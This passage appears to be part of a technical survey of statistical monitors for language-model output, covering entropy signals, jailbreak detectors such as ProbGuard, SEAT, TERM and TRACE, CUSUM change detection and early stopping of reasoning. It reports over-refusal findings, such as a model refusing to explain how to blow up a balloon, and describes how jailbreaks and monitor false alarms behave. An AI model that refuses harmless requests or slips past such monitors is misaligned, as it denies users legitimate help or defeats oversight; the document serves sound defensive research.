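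Mistakes in reasoning can be hard to spot for a similar reason, since each line may follow smoothly from a wrong line above it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to score each token of a solution for error. They tested these detectors on answers to Math-500, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, using labels from GPT-5 and o3. On flawed solutions, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 64 out of 100, up from 10 before training. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.

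The small detector also flagged about 5 per cent of tokens in correct solutions, which is far too many for a system that halts at the first alarm. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged about 1 per cent. Unlike entropy, these detectors can use the content of the solution, but they require running a second model.

### Harmful answers and refusals

The best-known finding about harmful answers is that they are more uncertain than refusals. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They averaged the entropy over all tokens in each response and compared refusals with harmful answers.

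| Model | Mean entropy, refusals | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Largest gap between power and false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 57 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 48 points |

The last column comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which gives the largest gap any single threshold could achieve on the same data between the share of harmful answers caught and the share of refusals wrongly flagged. A gap of 57 points might mean catching 80 per cent of harmful answers while flagging 23 per cent of refusals. The signal is clearly real, but it is too weak to use alone. The threshold also has to be set separately for each model. A cut-off of 0.82, halfway between the two means for Llama-3.1-8B, would classify the average refusal from Qwen2.5-3B as harmful.

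Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which repeats refusals so often that models learn a few very probable phrases for them. They found the lowest entropy on words that express refusal or risk, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and the highest on words that signal compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "steps".

Their training experiment supports a link between entropy and refusal. They rewarded models for low-entropy responses, without indicating which responses were safe. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in resisting 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84.3 to 99.1 per cent. Rewarding high entropy reduced it to 72.1 per cent, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2 per cent. Longer training for low entropy also made the models refuse some harmless questions.

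A confident refusal can be a mistake. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on refusals with and without the stock sentences that open most refusals in a safety-training dataset, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request". Both versions kept the explanations. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B complied 39 per cent of the time when its training included the stock sentences and 71 per cent when it did not. One version refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Stock phrasing may also partly explain why refusals have low entropy. If so, the difference in entropy between refusals and other responses would be smaller for models that learn to refuse in more varied language.

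The larger problem for a monitor is that the comparison covers only harmful answers and refusals, and most of an assistant's output is neither. A soup recipe is also likely to contain "Sure", "Here" and "steps", so high entropy may indicate that the model is complying with a request, whether or not the request is harmful. We can't work out from the gap between harmful answers and refusals how many harmless answers the monitor would flag.

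### Jailbreaks and changes in entropy

Two studies from 2026 examine both the level of entropy and how it changes. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy while models processed prompts, before generation began. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into a next-token distribution, and measured how consistently entropy rose or fell from one prompt token to the next.

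About 69 per cent of the way through the layers, the share of steps in the direction associated with harmful prompts separated them from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 for Gemma-7b. That direction was downward for Llama and Qwen but upward for Gemma, so a rule written for one model could mislabel harmful prompts as harmless, and vice versa, on another. The researchers set each model's direction using separate data.

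The signal was generally weaker at the final layer, which produces the probabilities an outside monitor can receive. At that layer, Kendall's τ, which measures the overall trend by comparing entropy at every pair of positions, had an average AUROC of 0.718 for Llama, 0.743 for Qwen and 0.458 for Gemma.

Nikolenko and colleagues also replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. The average AUROC for the share of steps fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. All three are below 0.5, so the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more harmful than the real harmful prompts. They conclude that the method detects how a prompt is built rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They did not check whether the prompts led to harmful answers, so these results provide little evidence about risk during generation.

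Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do act during generation, but they use the entropy of attention. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current step, and its entropy is high when the influence is spread over many tokens. TERM measures attention entropy over the last part of the prompt and uses it as a baseline:

$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

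Here $H_t$ is the attention entropy over recent tokens and $\delta$ is a margin for small, harmless increases. When the entropy keeps rising, TERM weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of jailbreaks the model resisted from 38 to 97 per cent and reduced refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent.

Without the baseline, the model still resisted 94 per cent of jailbreaks but refused 78 per cent of the harmless requests. This probably exaggerates the value of the baseline. Entropy is never negative, so with nothing subtracted, almost every step would count as a rise and the intervention would stay on nearly all the time. The result still shows why a fixed threshold for high entropy can lead a model to refuse harmless requests, since attention entropy varies between prompts even when nothing is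 wrong.

### Reading the alternatives themselves

Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens the model is choosing between. Suppose a response can begin with "Sure" at 0.55 or "Sorry" at 0.45. The entropy is 0.69 nats. It would be the same if the second option were "Certainly", even though the model would then comply either way instead of refusing almost half the time.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) preserves this information. Its monitor receives the user's prompt and, in the main tests, the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first ten steps. It converts each token into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the vectors, weighting each by its token's probability. A language model with up to 8 billion parameters then estimates the chance that the finished response will be unsafe.

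To create the training targets, Huang and colleagues stopped a model after a few tokens and sampled 16 different continuations from the same point. A judge model marked each complete response as safe or unsafe:

$$\tilde C_k = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J(R_k^{(n)})$$

Here $J$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. If four of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target after $k$ tokens is 0.25. ProbGuard therefore learns to predict how likely the full response is to be unsafe, whereas an ordinary guard model classifies the text so far.

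For Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, ProbGuard's forecasts had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for the best competing monitor. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.34 on a scale from zero to one. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the training targets, because the competing monitors had not learned to forecast the same quantity. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that received only the chosen tokens, and its Brier score was 0.0159. Adding the probabilities reduced the error by 11 per cent, and by about 21 per cent on Llama and Gemma.

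In a test of six jailbreak methods against Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate from 54 to 0.8 per cent on one set of harmful requests and from 38 to 0.7 per cent on another. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that reads text, reduced the rates to 3.7 and 1.2 per cent. But all the requests in this test were harmful, so a monitor that blocked everything would have reduced both rates to zero. Huang and colleagues do not report how often ProbGuard flags harmless requests, which an operator would need to know before using it to halt text after ten tokens.

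Each check takes about 36 milliseconds with the 8-billion-parameter version and about 13 with the smallest version, on the researchers' hardware. According to the model card on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service, results depend on the monitored model, its tokenizer and the sampling settings, and the evaluation was mainly in English. The card recommends checking complete responses as well in high-risk uses.

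### Monitoring several failures at once

Raising an alarm whenever entropy falls below one fixed limit or rises above another is unlikely to work for both leaks and harmful answers, because the two can have almost the same entropy. PRISM's average for leaked outputs corresponds to about 0.98 nats with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the averages for harmful answers in the *Safety Instincts* experiment run from 1.02 to 1.41. The leaks are low compared with PRISM's clean outputs, which average about 1.9 nats, while the harmful answers are high compared with refusals, which average between 0.48 and 0.91. The comparison between the two studies is approximate because their models and tasks differ.

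PRISM's single weighted score rises when entropy falls. This helps it detect copied secrets, but the same weight would lower the score of a harmful answer with high entropy. A monitor for several failures therefore needs a separate score for each one. Each score needs its own threshold, a rule for whether low or high uncertainty raises it, and a reference level taken from acceptable text of the same kind by the same model.

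The monitor also needs evidence from the text to interpret each score. For secrets, it can combine low entropy with a match against known credentials, so that a software licence doesn't trigger an alarm. For loops, it can count repeated phrases over a window longer than the phrase. To detect harmful answers, it needs some information about meaning, either from the alternative tokens, as in ProbGuard, or from a guard model. A fact-checker can use high entropy to find uncertain claims, but the operator also has to check some confident claims against a reliable source, because their probabilities don't show which ones are false.

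Using separate scores increases false alarms. If each of four scores interrupts 1 per cent of acceptable responses, and the interruptions are independent, the monitor interrupts 3.9 per cent of them overall. An operator who can accept only 1 per cent overall must set each threshold more strictly, and will miss more of every kind of failure.

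## Tracking risk across many tokens

A risk score is noisy at any single token, whichever failure it is meant to catch. Names, numbers and the first words of sentences are hard to predict even in good text, so entropy jumps at these points and drops a token later. Combining scores over time can separate a lasting change from these jumps. The scores from the first token to the current one form the risk trajectory, which a monitor must reduce to one number before applying a threshold. Methods for this differ mainly in how quickly they discount old scores and how they treat a long, harmless response.

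### Windows

A window mean averages the last $w$ scores:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} r_i$$

If the noise in token scores is independent, the mean of ten scores varies about a third as much as a single score. But averaging also dilutes short passages. An eight-token password fills a fifth of a 40-token window, so even if the score rises by 1 at each of its tokens, the mean rises by only 0.2. The window should therefore be about as long as the passage the monitor has to catch, which is much shorter for a password than for a false paragraph. Tapwal and colleagues use a ten-token window for PRISM, about the length of a typical credential.

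Low-scoring tokens don't dilute the maximum, but it can only grow as the response gets longer. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A fixed threshold on the maximum is therefore more likely to halt a long harmless answer than a short one.

To prepare PRISM's training data, Tapwal and colleagues slide the window over each finished output and keep the highest value of each feature separately. The result can be a combination of values that never occurred in any single window. For example, the high concentration might come from a line of boilerplate and the credential-like pattern from an invented example three paragraphs later.

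### Slopes and rank trends

A window mean shows the level of risk but not whether it is rising. The usual measure of a rise is the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (i-\bar i)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sum_i (i-\bar i)^2}$$

A single spike can dominate this slope. If nine scores are 0.1 and the tenth is 1.1, the slope is 0.055 per token, the same as for a steady climb from 0.10 to 0.59. The slope increases in proportion to the height of the spike. It also depends on the units of the score, so a threshold set for entropy in nats can't be reused for normalised entropy.

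Spearman's correlation avoids both problems by replacing each score with its rank and correlating the ranks with the token positions. The steady climb then has a correlation of 1, and the lone spike has 0.52 however tall it is. But a climb from 0.100 to 0.109 also has a correlation of 1, because ranking discards the size of the rise.

*When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs Spearman's correlation with the von Neumann ratio, which divides the average squared change between neighbouring scores by the variance of all the scores. The ratio is about 2 for independent noise and nearly 0 for a smooth climb, so it helps distinguish a trend from a zigzag. The method computes both measures from the entropy of the first 64 tokens of a trial answer, then decides whether the model should answer directly, answer normally or reason step by step. If entropy falls smoothly, the model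 reasons step by step. Across 15 benchmarks and seven models, this cut token use by 16 to 55 per cent at similar accuracy.

That result can't be used directly to monitor risk. In this study, a rising trend meant that explicit reasoning would probably help little, which is no reason to halt the text. Different models also showed different trends on the same task.

### Moving averages

An exponential moving average gives old scores less and less weight instead of dropping them at the edge of a window:

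$$R_t = \rho R_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,U_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the risk at the current token and $\rho$ controls how long earlier tokens influence the average. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a starting value of zero, a single token with a risk of 1 raises the average to only 0.1, and it takes seven such tokens in a row to pass 0.5. A five-token secret would raise the average to only 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would not catch it.

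Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, use this average in a system called SEAT to prevent needless refusals. Their example is the question "How to kill a process in Linux", where a check on single tokens can trigger a refusal at the word "kill". SEAT uses a separate reward model with a billion parameters, which gives each likely next token $v$ a safety probability $s_t(v)$. The risk at one step is the probability-weighted lack of safety:

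$$U_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl(1-s_t(v)\bigr)$$

Suppose the next token is either "kill", with a probability of 0.7 and a safety score of 0.2, or one alternative, with a probability of 0.3 and a safety score of 0.9. The risk is 0.59, but a moving average with $\rho = 0.9$ that was at zero rises only to 0.059.

SEAT writes several continuations, or branches, in parallel and converts the smoothed risk of each into a safety score:

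$$S_t = w_{\text{abs}}\,e^{-\gamma_{\text{abs}} R_t} + w_{\text{rel}}\,e^{-\gamma_{\text{rel}}(R_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the risk across branches, the two $\gamma$ constants set how steeply safety falls with risk, and the weights $w$ add up to one. SEAT refuses only if every branch falls below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise returns the branch with the highest final score.

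The least risky branch never has a risk above the mean, so its relative term is always at least 1 and its score is at least $w_{\text{rel}}$. SEAT can therefore refuse only if $\tau$ is greater than $w_{\text{rel}}$, even when all the branches are harmful.

Tan and colleagues tested SEAT on five older models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, against four kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless questions that sound harmful. SEAT had the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. A rival method, SafeDecoding, resisted attacks slightly better in some settings but refused many more harmless questions. Tan and colleagues also prove that, at the same false-alarm rate, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is lower with smoothing than with single-token checks. This doesn't prove that the actual success rate is lower.

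SEAT's average starts at zero, so it understates risk in the opening tokens. With $\rho = 0.9$, a constant risk of 0.8 gives an average of 0.08 after the first token and 0.33 after the fifth. Dividing $R_t$ by $1-\rho^t$ removes this bias, but SEAT's published formula omits this correction.

### The share of rising steps

PRISM's trend feature is the fraction of steps so far at which the risk score went up:

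$$f_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=2}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i > r_{i-1}\,]$$

Tapwal and colleagues call this a robust measure of escalation because it ignores the size of each step. However, noise alone produces a value of about one half, because if the scores are independent draws from one distribution, either of two neighbours is equally likely to be higher.

The feature also reacts more slowly as the response gets longer. If 100 of the first 200 steps were rises and the next ten are all rises, the share moves from 0.50 to 110/210, or 0.52. A typical credential would be complete by then, but the change is little more than one standard deviation of what pure noise produces over 200 steps.

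A slow climb is also very hard to detect by counting rises. If the average score climbs by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation at every token, it is ten standard deviations higher after 100 tokens, and a window mean would show this clearly. But noise still determines the direction of almost every step, so only about 53 per cent of the steps are rises.

The definition of $f_t$ is also circular, because it includes the current score $r_t$, which PRISM computes partly from $f_t$. A working program has to stop the count one step earlier or use a provisional score. The trend feature received a weight of 0.188 in training, the seventh largest of 16 and about 6 per cent of the total positive weight, so PRISM relies little on it.

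Counting rises in entropy works better over a few carefully measured steps. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, stopped a model after each step of a written solution, sampled five completions and computed the entropy of their final answers. On 300 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 68.8 per cent of the time when this entropy never rose and 46.8 per cent when it rose at least once. The total fall in entropy didn't predict correctness, partly because some solutions converged quickly on a wrong answer. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 63.7 per cent when entropy never rose and 30.4 per cent when it did.

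Some of this effect may come from length, since a longer solution has more steps at which entropy can rise. Ranking solutions from shortest to longest was about as good overall at selecting the correct ones, but a regression that controlled for length still found an effect of the rises. The gap on the grade-school problems shrank to an average of 9 points when Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

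### Cumulative hazard

A different approach treats each token as a small chance for the response to become harmful. The hazard $q_i$ is the probability that this happens at token $i$, given that it hasn't happened before. The cumulative risk is then

$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing*. Their system, TRACE, is unrelated to the question-answering study of the same name discussed earlier. A small neural network estimates the hazard at each token from the model's hidden states, and the system can stop generation when $R_t$ crosses a threshold, set at 0.5 in the main tests.

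Small hazards accumulate under this formula. If $q$ is 0.001 at every token of a harmless response, the risk reaches 0.26 after 300 tokens and passes 0.5 at token 693. The risk also can never fall, so if a response quotes a threat and then explains how to report it to the police, the explanation can't cancel the risk that the quotation added.

Training offsets part of this problem. Garg and colleagues train the network on the final value of $R_t$ and a label for the whole response, so it must learn hazards low enough for long harmless responses to finish with a low risk. For the risk to stay below 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, the hazard must average less than 0.0007. On S-Eval, one of their two datasets, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of responses, but this was also true of Kelp, an earlier streaming detector, so accumulation may not be the main cause.

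A risk that never falls also has the advantage that checking it at every token adds no false alarms compared with checking only at the end, because it stays above the threshold once it crosses. A score that can fall may cross the threshold partway through a harmless response and then drop back, so every check is another chance for a false alarm. This probably explains the pattern in the following false-alarm rates, which are the shares of harmless responses that trigger an alarm.

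| Model and dataset | Kelp, finished response | Kelp, every token | TRACE, finished response | TRACE, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
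| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Kelp's rate goes up in all six cases when the check runs at every token, while TRACE's stays nearly the same. TRACE judges finished responses with a separate output, so its two columns don't come from the same score. TRACE's F1 for checks at every token ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 and was higher than Kelp's in five of the six cases. The training data has no labels for individual tokens, so the token where $R_t$ crosses the threshold doesn't show where the harmful content begins.

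### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also adds up evidence but discards it when the text returns to normal:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is a standardised score that is close to zero on average in acceptable text, and $k$ is the slack, an amount subtracted at every step. The alarm triggers when $S_t$ reaches the threshold $h$. The following example shows a short sequence with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5.

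| Token | Score $x_t$ | $S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 (alarm) |

The sum returns to zero at token 3, so the spike at token 2 has no later effect, whereas the sustained rise from token 4 triggers the alarm at token 6. Because the last reset before the alarm was at token 3, the change probably began at token 4.

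The best evidence to add up is the log-likelihood ratio, $\log f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)$, where $f_0$ is the distribution of scores in acceptable text and $f_1$ their distribution after the onset. This ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it. If both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean shifts from 0 to $\mu$, the ratio is

$$\mu x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = \mu\left(x_t - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)$$

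The slack should therefore be half the shift the monitor is meant to detect, so the example's slack of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. If a failure lowers the score, as copying a secret lowers entropy, the operator first reverses the score's sign.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compare CUSUM with windows, but they test prompts rather than model output. They look for jailbreak suffixes, strings that an attacker's program optimises and appends to a harmful request. Their baseline comes from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. They subtract the system prompt's median entropy from each user token's entropy, then divide by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect.

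On Llama-2-7B, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts of similar overall perplexity, CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.82. Averaging surprisal over windows of 1 to 20 tokens reached at most 0.74. CUSUM also located the attack better, with 79.6 per cent of its alarms inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for the windowed averages.

These tests used a slack of zero. With no slack, the sum falls only by chance in ordinary text, so a long harmless prompt can cross the threshold. A slack of −0.5 gave an even higher F1 on all six models, but it adds half a standard deviation per token to average text, so some of the improvement may come from the length of the prompts rather than their entropy.

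### Why log-probability plus entropy has mean zero

CUSUM needs evidence that tends to fall in acceptable text and rise in unacceptable text. One tempting candidate is the difference between a token's log-probability and the value the model's own distribution leads us to expect. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why it doesn't work. If the sampler draws token $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected log-probability is

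$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x_t)\mid x_{<t}] = \sum_i p_i \log p_i = -H_t$$

so the difference is

$$D_t = \log p(x_t) + H_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D_t\mid x_{<t}] = 0$$

In the Australian example from the first section, $D_t$ is −0.105 + 0.325 = 0.220 for "Canberra" and −2.303 + 0.325 = −1.978 for "Sydney". These values cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, 0.90 and 0.10. The running sum of $D_t$ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value, so it doesn't tend to rise or fall whether the model is usually right or usually wrong.

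Ettifouri and colleagues conclude that the sum carries no information about correctness. This is slightly too strong, because "Sydney" does produce a large negative step here. But if the two probabilities were swapped, the true answer would produce that step instead. The sum shows whether the model assigned high probabilities to the sampled tokens but, like entropy, it can't show whether those probabilities match the facts.

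Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that over a long text that a model has written, the average surprisal converges to the average entropy, so the average of $D_t$ converges to zero. The proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent, and the result holds whether or not the text is true.

The sum hardly changes when the model repeats itself with high confidence. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.001, the log-probability is −0.001 and the entropy is 0.008. $D_t$ is about 0.007 each time the model repeats the expected token, so 100 such tokens add about 0.7, less than half the size of the single step for "Sydney".

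The zero mean depends on computing log-probability and entropy from the distribution the sampler used. If an interface returns values for temperature 1 while the sampler runs at 0.5, $D_t$ averages about 0.19 in the Australian example, and the sum rises steadily solely because of the temperature setting.

Ettifouri and colleagues tested the sum on artificial token streams, 100 of each kind. An alarm based on a standard limit for martingales went off on 63 per cent of healthy streams but only 42 per cent of confident loops.

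### A CUSUM that also detects repetition

Their replacement, e-CUSUM, uses a score that combines repetition with uncertainty:

$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ measures the share of recent text that consists of repeated phrases, and $u_t$ measures jumps in entropy relative to recent tokens. When the output loops, $r_t$ approaches 1 even though entropy is close to zero.

The accumulation follows the logic of a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and at each token bets that $a_t$ will exceed a healthy baseline $\mu_0$. The gambler's money after $n$ tokens is

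$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda(a_t-\mu_0)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the expected value of $a_t$ never exceeds $\mu_0$ in healthy text, whatever came before, the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$, even if the monitor checks at every token. With $\delta = 0.05$, the money reaches 20 units in at most 5 per cent of healthy responses.

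The monitor that Ettifouri and colleagues ran takes the logarithm and adds CUSUM's reset:

$$S_n = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{n-1}+\log(1+\lambda(a_n-\mu_0))\bigr)$$

The reset prevents a long opening without problems from hiding a later failure, but it also invalidates the guarantee. In the betting analogy, the reset restores the gambler's balance to the starting stake whenever it falls below that amount.

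The first version used a baseline of 0.15, but $a_t$ averaged 0.23 in healthy text. The sum therefore rose in almost every response, and 93 to 95 per cent of them set off an alarm. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the average healthy token would add about 0.04, enough to reach log 20 after roughly 80 tokens. The researchers then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of $a_t$ across tokens in healthy responses.

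After this calibration, the detector caught 46 per cent of the bad responses from a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and 61 per cent of its alarms were correct. About 38 per cent of all responses were bad, so random alarms would have been correct about that often. For the uncompressed model, the detector caught 56 per cent of bad responses, and 57 per cent of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rate was about 20 per cent per response, four times the nominal 5 per cent.

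The evidence comes from 100 grade-school mathematics problems, one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one random seed. The researchers didn't strictly separate the responses used for calibration from those used for evaluation. When the system backtracked after alarms, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent for the compressed model and from 68 to 72 per cent for the uncompressed one. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model wrote about 28 per cent more tokens. These gains appear to come from the uncalibrated version, because the paper reports calibrated results only from rescoring existing responses.

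Loops were also rare on these problems. The more common failure was not stopping. Among the compressed model's wrong answers, 49 per cent reached the 2,048-token limit, compared with 6 per cent of its correct ones. A repetition score can miss such responses if the wording keeps changing.

### Ending reasoning early

Operators can also use the same statistics to save tokens. Reasoning models often keep generating text long after they have reached an answer, so an operator can stop them once their uncertainty stabilises.

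Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, temporarily insert the marker that ends the reasoning after each paragraph and measure the entropy $e_n$ of the next token. They follow it with a moving average and a moving variance:

$$M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1}+\alpha e_n, \qquad V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1}+\alpha(e_n-M_n)^2$$

The reasoning stops when the variance falls below a threshold. Both estimates start at zero, so the method divides $V_n$ by $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this makes the first variance estimate five times larger and helps prevent an immediate stop.

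The method used 12 to 22 per cent fewer tokens on two sets of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. Entropy measured inside the reasoning text was much noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy. The method also works without access to the reasoning model's probabilities. In one test, a local model with 4 billion parameters read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and supplied the entropy. But a low variance means only that the entropy has stopped changing, so the method can also stop a model that is stuck between two answers.

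*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM instead. After each reasoning step, the method prompts the model for an answer and averages the entropy over the answer's tokens. CUSUM then accumulates the log-likelihood ratio between a low-entropy "confidence" phase and a high-entropy "uncertainty" phase, so an alarm means that the model has probably settled on an answer. Average accuracy was 63.1 per cent with 11.1 per cent fewer tokens, while two previous early-stopping methods reached 59.8 and 58.7 per cent.

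Xu, He and colleagues describe the change between the phases as abrupt. Their averaged graph exaggerates this because they aligned the responses at the point where entropy fell most steeply. Answer accuracy still rose from below 20 per cent before the change to above 60 per cent after it. That makes the change useful for saving tokens, but many confident answers after it are still wrong.

Neighbouring steps are also not independent, although the standard theory of CUSUM assumes they are. The paper cites a result that CUSUM can still detect a shift in the mean under mild dependence, but this doesn't guarantee that the actual false-alarm rate will match the calculated one. Token-level monitors have the same problem, which matters for setting thresholds.

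### Recurrent networks

All the methods above have a fixed rule for forgetting. A recurrent network learns its own rule from examples. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which both TRACE and HALT use, updates a vector $\mathbf{m}_t$ at each token:

$$\mathbf{m}_t = (1-\mathbf{z}_t)\odot \mathbf{m}_{t-1} + \mathbf{z}_t\odot \tilde{\mathbf{m}}_t$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{m}}_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current input and its memory, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The update is a moving average in which the network computes a new weight $\mathbf{z}_t$ at each token, with a separate value for each entry. A weight near zero preserves old evidence, and a weight near one replaces it, much like a CUSUM reset. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) interprets a forward-only recurrent network as a learned CUSUM to study the limits on detection delay.

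Shapiro and colleagues tested how much this kind of memory helps detect false statements. They trained different detectors on the same responses and log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors received only summary statistics for each response, while others received the full sequence.

| Detector | Input | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Summary statistics | 0.418 |
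| Logistic regression | Summary statistics | 0.430 |
| Convolutional network | Full sequence | 0.565 |
| GRU, forward only | Full sequence | 0.600 |
| Transformer | Full sequence | 0.618 |
| GRU, forward and backward | Full sequence | 0.670 |

The forward-only GRU scores 0.17 higher than the best detector based on summary statistics, so the order and timing of the log-probabilities carry a lot of information. Response length explains little of HALT's performance, because length alone predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

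Reading backward as well adds another 0.07, but a live monitor can't do this because the later tokens don't exist yet. It could run the two-way network on the text so far, but at the start of a false statement it would still lack the later words that may make the error recognisable.

Even 0.600 probably overestimates performance in live use. HALT averages its internal vectors over the 15 per cent of tokens where they are largest, and it can select those tokens only once the response is complete. The experiment therefore measures how well a forward-only network scores finished text, not how early it would raise an alarm.

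The learned memory is also specific to one model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the two-way detector trained on Llama to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 they report for weighted random guessing. An operator who changes models has to train a new detector, which takes minutes on one GPU once labelled responses are available.

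## How quickly an alarm can be raised

Someone reading live text needs to know how many false or harmful words will appear before the alarm. HALT's F1 doesn't measure this delay, and neither does the streaming content monitor's 18 per cent, which is measured from the start of the response rather than from the onset of the false or harmful text. Statisticians study this delay under the name quickest change detection. They treat the onset as the moment when a stream of signals switches from distribution $f_0$ to $f_1$, and look for the rule that detects the switch soonest without raising too many false alarms.

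### Run length and delay

The average run length to false alarm, or ARL, is the average number of tokens a monitor reads before it raises an alarm in text that never goes wrong. Its inverse, 1/ARL, is the false-alarm rate per token. The expected delay is

$$\text{delay} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[(t_{\text{alarm}}-\theta)^+\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ is the onset and the plus sign means that an alarm before the onset counts as zero.

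A lower threshold shortens both the detection delay and the run length before a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would catch the change sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

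The delay also depends on the text before the onset. If CUSUM's running sum is already high when the failure begins, the alarm comes sooner. The statistician Gary Lorden therefore defined delay for the worst case, the combination of onset and preceding text that delays the alarm longest. For CUSUM, that is when the sum is zero at the onset.

### Lorden's bound

The information each token carries about the change is the average log-likelihood ratio after the onset:

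$$D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right]$$

Lorden proved that for any rule

$$\text{delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \text{ARL}}{D}\,(1+o(1))$$

where $o(1)$ is a correction that vanishes as the run length grows.

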